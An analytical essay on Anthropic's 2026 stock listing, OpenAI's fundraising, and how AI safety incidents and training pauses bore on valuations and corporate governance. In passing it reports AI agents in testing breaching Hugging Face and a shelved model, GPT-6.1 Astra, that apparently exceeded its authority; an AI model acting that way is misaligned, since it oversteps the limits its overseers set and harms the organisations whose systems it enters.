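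Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. The company later delayed the start of training for another model to improve security, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

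In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others.

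Slowing down, or "pacing", in this sense still allows rapid progress. Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses 90. The Los Angeles Times also describes a METR finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. On Amodei's scale that would be 120 miles an hour, though he meant the speeds as an illustration, not a measurement.

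### Raising money between incidents

Customers kept buying from Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter (July to September), which included both of OpenAI's incidents and Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, to $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Revenue at OpenAI, whose agents had breached Hugging Face, rose by about 50%, to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

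Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the previous quarter. The incidents could have contributed, but few companies that size could keep growing at that rate, and cheaper competitors were also pushing prices down, as CNA's *Was Anthropic’s record US$81 billion listing a vote of confidence in AI?* points out.

Some claims about OpenAI's revenue are harder to assess. In October, a source told Reuters that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had put it near $70 billion in September. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, so the $50 billion figure is much easier to believe than Axios's.

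News that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion came out during its September pause, one day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion because of growing concern about spending on AI infrastructure. The incidents may also have contributed, but even the reduced valuation was 47% higher than in March.

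OpenAI also put off its listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing "ill-advised", and CNA reports that the company ruled it out until 2027, citing safety. OpenAI had a financial reason to wait as well, since its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value moved more with financial news than with safety news. In early October, after the summer's incidents, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Demand then recovered enough for Anthropic to raise its offer price to $83 a share, above the $70–78 it first proposed.

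The offer price also suggests that the incidents had little effect. In May private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times its second-quarter revenue at an annual rate. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times third-quarter revenue. Investors paid about the same per dollar of sales before and after the breaches became public. They might have paid more without the breaches, but slower growth and falling technology shares were also reasons to pay less.

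### The first days of trading

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. The total rose to $93.5 billion after its banks used their option to buy extra shares, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the day of the listing, up 17%. That gave the company a market value of about $1.3 trillion, or about $1.75 trillion including shares it has yet to issue, for example to employees.

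The next day the shares fell 9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, links the sell-off to the vast cost of data centres and to Jensen Huang's resignation a week earlier as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, but doesn't list safety as a cause.

An event study is of little use in explaining this fall, because one day of trading history is too little to measure how strongly Anthropic's shares move with the market. If they normally moved exactly with the Nasdaq, 3.7 percentage points of the fall would be specific to the company, but if they normally moved 1.7 times as much, the Nasdaq's decline would account for all of it.

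The fall on 24 November looks more like a reaction to safety news. Before the market opened that day, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Anthropic's shares fell 6.5%, to $81.91, while the Nasdaq fell 1.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

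But there were other possible causes:

- A filing late on 23 November showed that Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold over $280 million of shares.
- Anthropic's banks had already used their option on extra shares, which removed a possible source of support for the price.
- Nvidia had reinstated Huang the day before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that he strongly favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's.

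Anthropic's shares had also slipped on 23 November, when Huang's return sent the rest of the market up sharply, so they were already lagging the market before Mills's report came out. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the cause of the fall on the 24th wasn't immediately clear, which seems right.

Whatever caused the fall, it didn't last. In early December the shares closed at $121.04 (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*), 48% above their close on 24 November. They then dropped to $114.59 (Income Magazine, *Anthropic va fi inclus pe 21 decembrie în indicele Nasdaq 100*). Nobody could have solved the problems the employees described that quickly, so either investors had never been very worried about them or something else soon mattered more.

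### Why demand stayed strong

Investors ordered more than $500 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. By then they knew about the breaches, and Anthropic's filing had warned of "existential risks to humanity".

That number probably exaggerates the enthusiasm, because investors who expect to receive a fraction of the shares they ask for tend to ask for more. Anthropic also sold only about 6% of its shares to the public. The total reflects demand among the most willing buyers and doesn't show how many investors, if any, stayed away because they thought the company reckless.

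Those buyers may have thought the incidents would cost Anthropic and OpenAI very little. The breaches happened in tests, and revenue kept growing. Under the valuation formula, harm to outsiders lowers a company's value only if someone makes the company pay for it. A pause in training also doesn't stop a company from selling the models it already has. In *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, Primack (2026) wrote in September that existing models still had an enormous amount of untapped revenue.

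Another possibility is that buyers took the incidents as proof of capability. An agent that can break into a technology company might also do valuable work, and Mills reports that unreleased models had contributed to important mathematical proofs as well as the Hugging Face breach. But a company can't sell a model until it stays within its limits. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently didn't, and OpenAI couldn't earn anything from it while it was unreleased.

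Buyers may also have trusted the companies' response, since both disclosed incidents, paused work and promised to give outside evaluators access. That trust would have been more reasonable in August than in October. By then, OpenAI had had another incident after strengthening its defences, and evaluators had found weaknesses but hadn't verified that these were fixed.

An investor could believe all three to some extent, but they lead to different predictions about share prices.

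| What investors believe | A company discloses a breach by its agents | It announces a pause | Its fixes turn out to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The private cost is small | Hardly any change | A small fall because of the delay | Hardly any change, unless a court or regulator steps in |
| A breach proves capability | A rise, especially after an impressive breach | A rise if the pause hints at a stronger model, otherwise a fall | A rise if the new breach is impressive |
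| The company responds well | A fall, then a recovery as it responds | A rise | A large and lasting fall |

Neither company had a public share price between July and October, so nobody can check these predictions against the original incidents. A rough substitute is the market's reaction in November, when Mills reported that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies were struggling to control them. Investors who took danger as proof of capability should have bought on that news, and those who had trusted the response should have sold and stayed out. The shares fell and then recovered, which fits neither belief well. The simplest explanation is that the private cost was small, but one day of trading is weak evidence for that.

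Waiting for enough incidents to measure their effect on share prices would take too long. If Anthropic's shares have daily noise of 5%, which seems plausible after their first weeks, detecting an average effect of 1% would take about 96 independent incidents. Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking fund managers what they thought of the breaches, then comparing those who bought the shares with those who declined to buy. They could also compare breaches that reveal new abilities with equally costly failures that don't, such as an ordinary data leak. If investors value the new abilities, the shares should end up higher than expected only after the breaches that reveal them.

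### What the pauses cost

OpenAI stopped training while it was asking investors for $30 billion, which a company that always put money first would have no reason to do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta, which was speeding up. Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In the race model, a team that fears losing its lead instead cuts safety to stay ahead.

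OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they delayed all of its future profits by that long, they cost 0.7% of the company's value at a 10% discount rate, or about $8.6 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The true cost was probably lower because OpenAI stopped only some of its work, but it was still substantial and much larger than the fines Cruise paid.

The pauses could also have made financial sense. By the same arithmetic, they paid for themselves if they made a disaster that would destroy OpenAI 0.7 percentage points less likely. After the Hugging Face breach, another serious one could have brought lawsuits or strict regulation. Primack mentions a more cynical argument about Anthropic, that pacing would reduce its spending on computing and so make its accounts look better.

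Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than the training pauses because it delayed a product OpenAI could have sold. OpenAI had reportedly told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, so it had good reason to release the next version quickly. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that exceeds its authority could have harmed customers and led them to leave. But a less careful company might have released the model anyway.

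These decisions suggest that companies don't always put money ahead of safety, but they don't show that companies would choose safety if much more money were at stake. Both of OpenAI's pauses were short, and OpenAI decided when each should end. Shelving a release also doesn't remove the danger inside the company, since the agents that breached Hugging Face were already in testing. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

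### What a listing does to safety decisions

Anthropic's listing raises the worry that shareholders will want profits sooner than caution allows. Its spending commitments add to that pressure. CNA reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion by 2045, mostly on computing, with about half due by 2030 and $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to pay these bills, so a long pause could become unaffordable.

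Quarterly results can also tempt companies to neglect safety. US firms that narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts had more workplace injuries than those that missed them, and analysts now make forecasts about Anthropic. Its employees can sell their shares in stages, some of which are linked to earnings announcements, so many employees will care about the share price on particular dates. Several employees at leading AI companies told Mills that they already thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. People who agree to speak to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, but they also know much more than shareholders do.

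The listing also made it easier for Anthropic to afford a pause of several months, though it probably still can't afford one of several years. The company received about $117.6 billion before fees from the public and private sales. That is enough to pay the computing bills due over the next year and most of those for the year after, if they stay at $70 billion a year, but only about a quarter of what it has to pay by 2030.

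Primack describes an argument Anthropic might make, that being public improves safety through transparency. A listed company has to publish its accounts and tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's October filing included 93 pages of risk factors. But a general warning about catastrophe doesn't show how often the company's agents break their limits. A $1 billion loss would also be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value, so an incident that caused one might not count as material to investors, even if it ruined a smaller company whose systems the agents had entered.

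One of Anthropic's two unusual protections against shareholder pressure is its status as a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges its directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. This makes it easier for directors to defend an expensive delay in court, but it is much less useful for forcing them to delay, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests.

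The listing may have strengthened that right to sue. Shareholders in an unlisted company can sue only if they together own at least 2% of its shares, a stake that would have cost about $30 billion at Anthropic. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A group of worried citizens could raise that, but so could investors who want faster releases, and courts give directors wide discretion.

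The other protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its board. Because they own no shares, they have no reason to fear a falling share price. Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the Trust's power depends partly on who owns the company and how patient those owners are.

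The Trust can choose directors, but it doesn't run the company's tests, so it may depend on managers for information, as NASA's senior officials did. Evaluators inside Anthropic could help if they reported directly to the trustees.

At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. A real test of that promise would be a quarter in which Anthropic could meet analysts' forecasts only by releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. Holding the model back would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic would keep it than the pauses of 2026, which Anthropic made before it had public shareholders.
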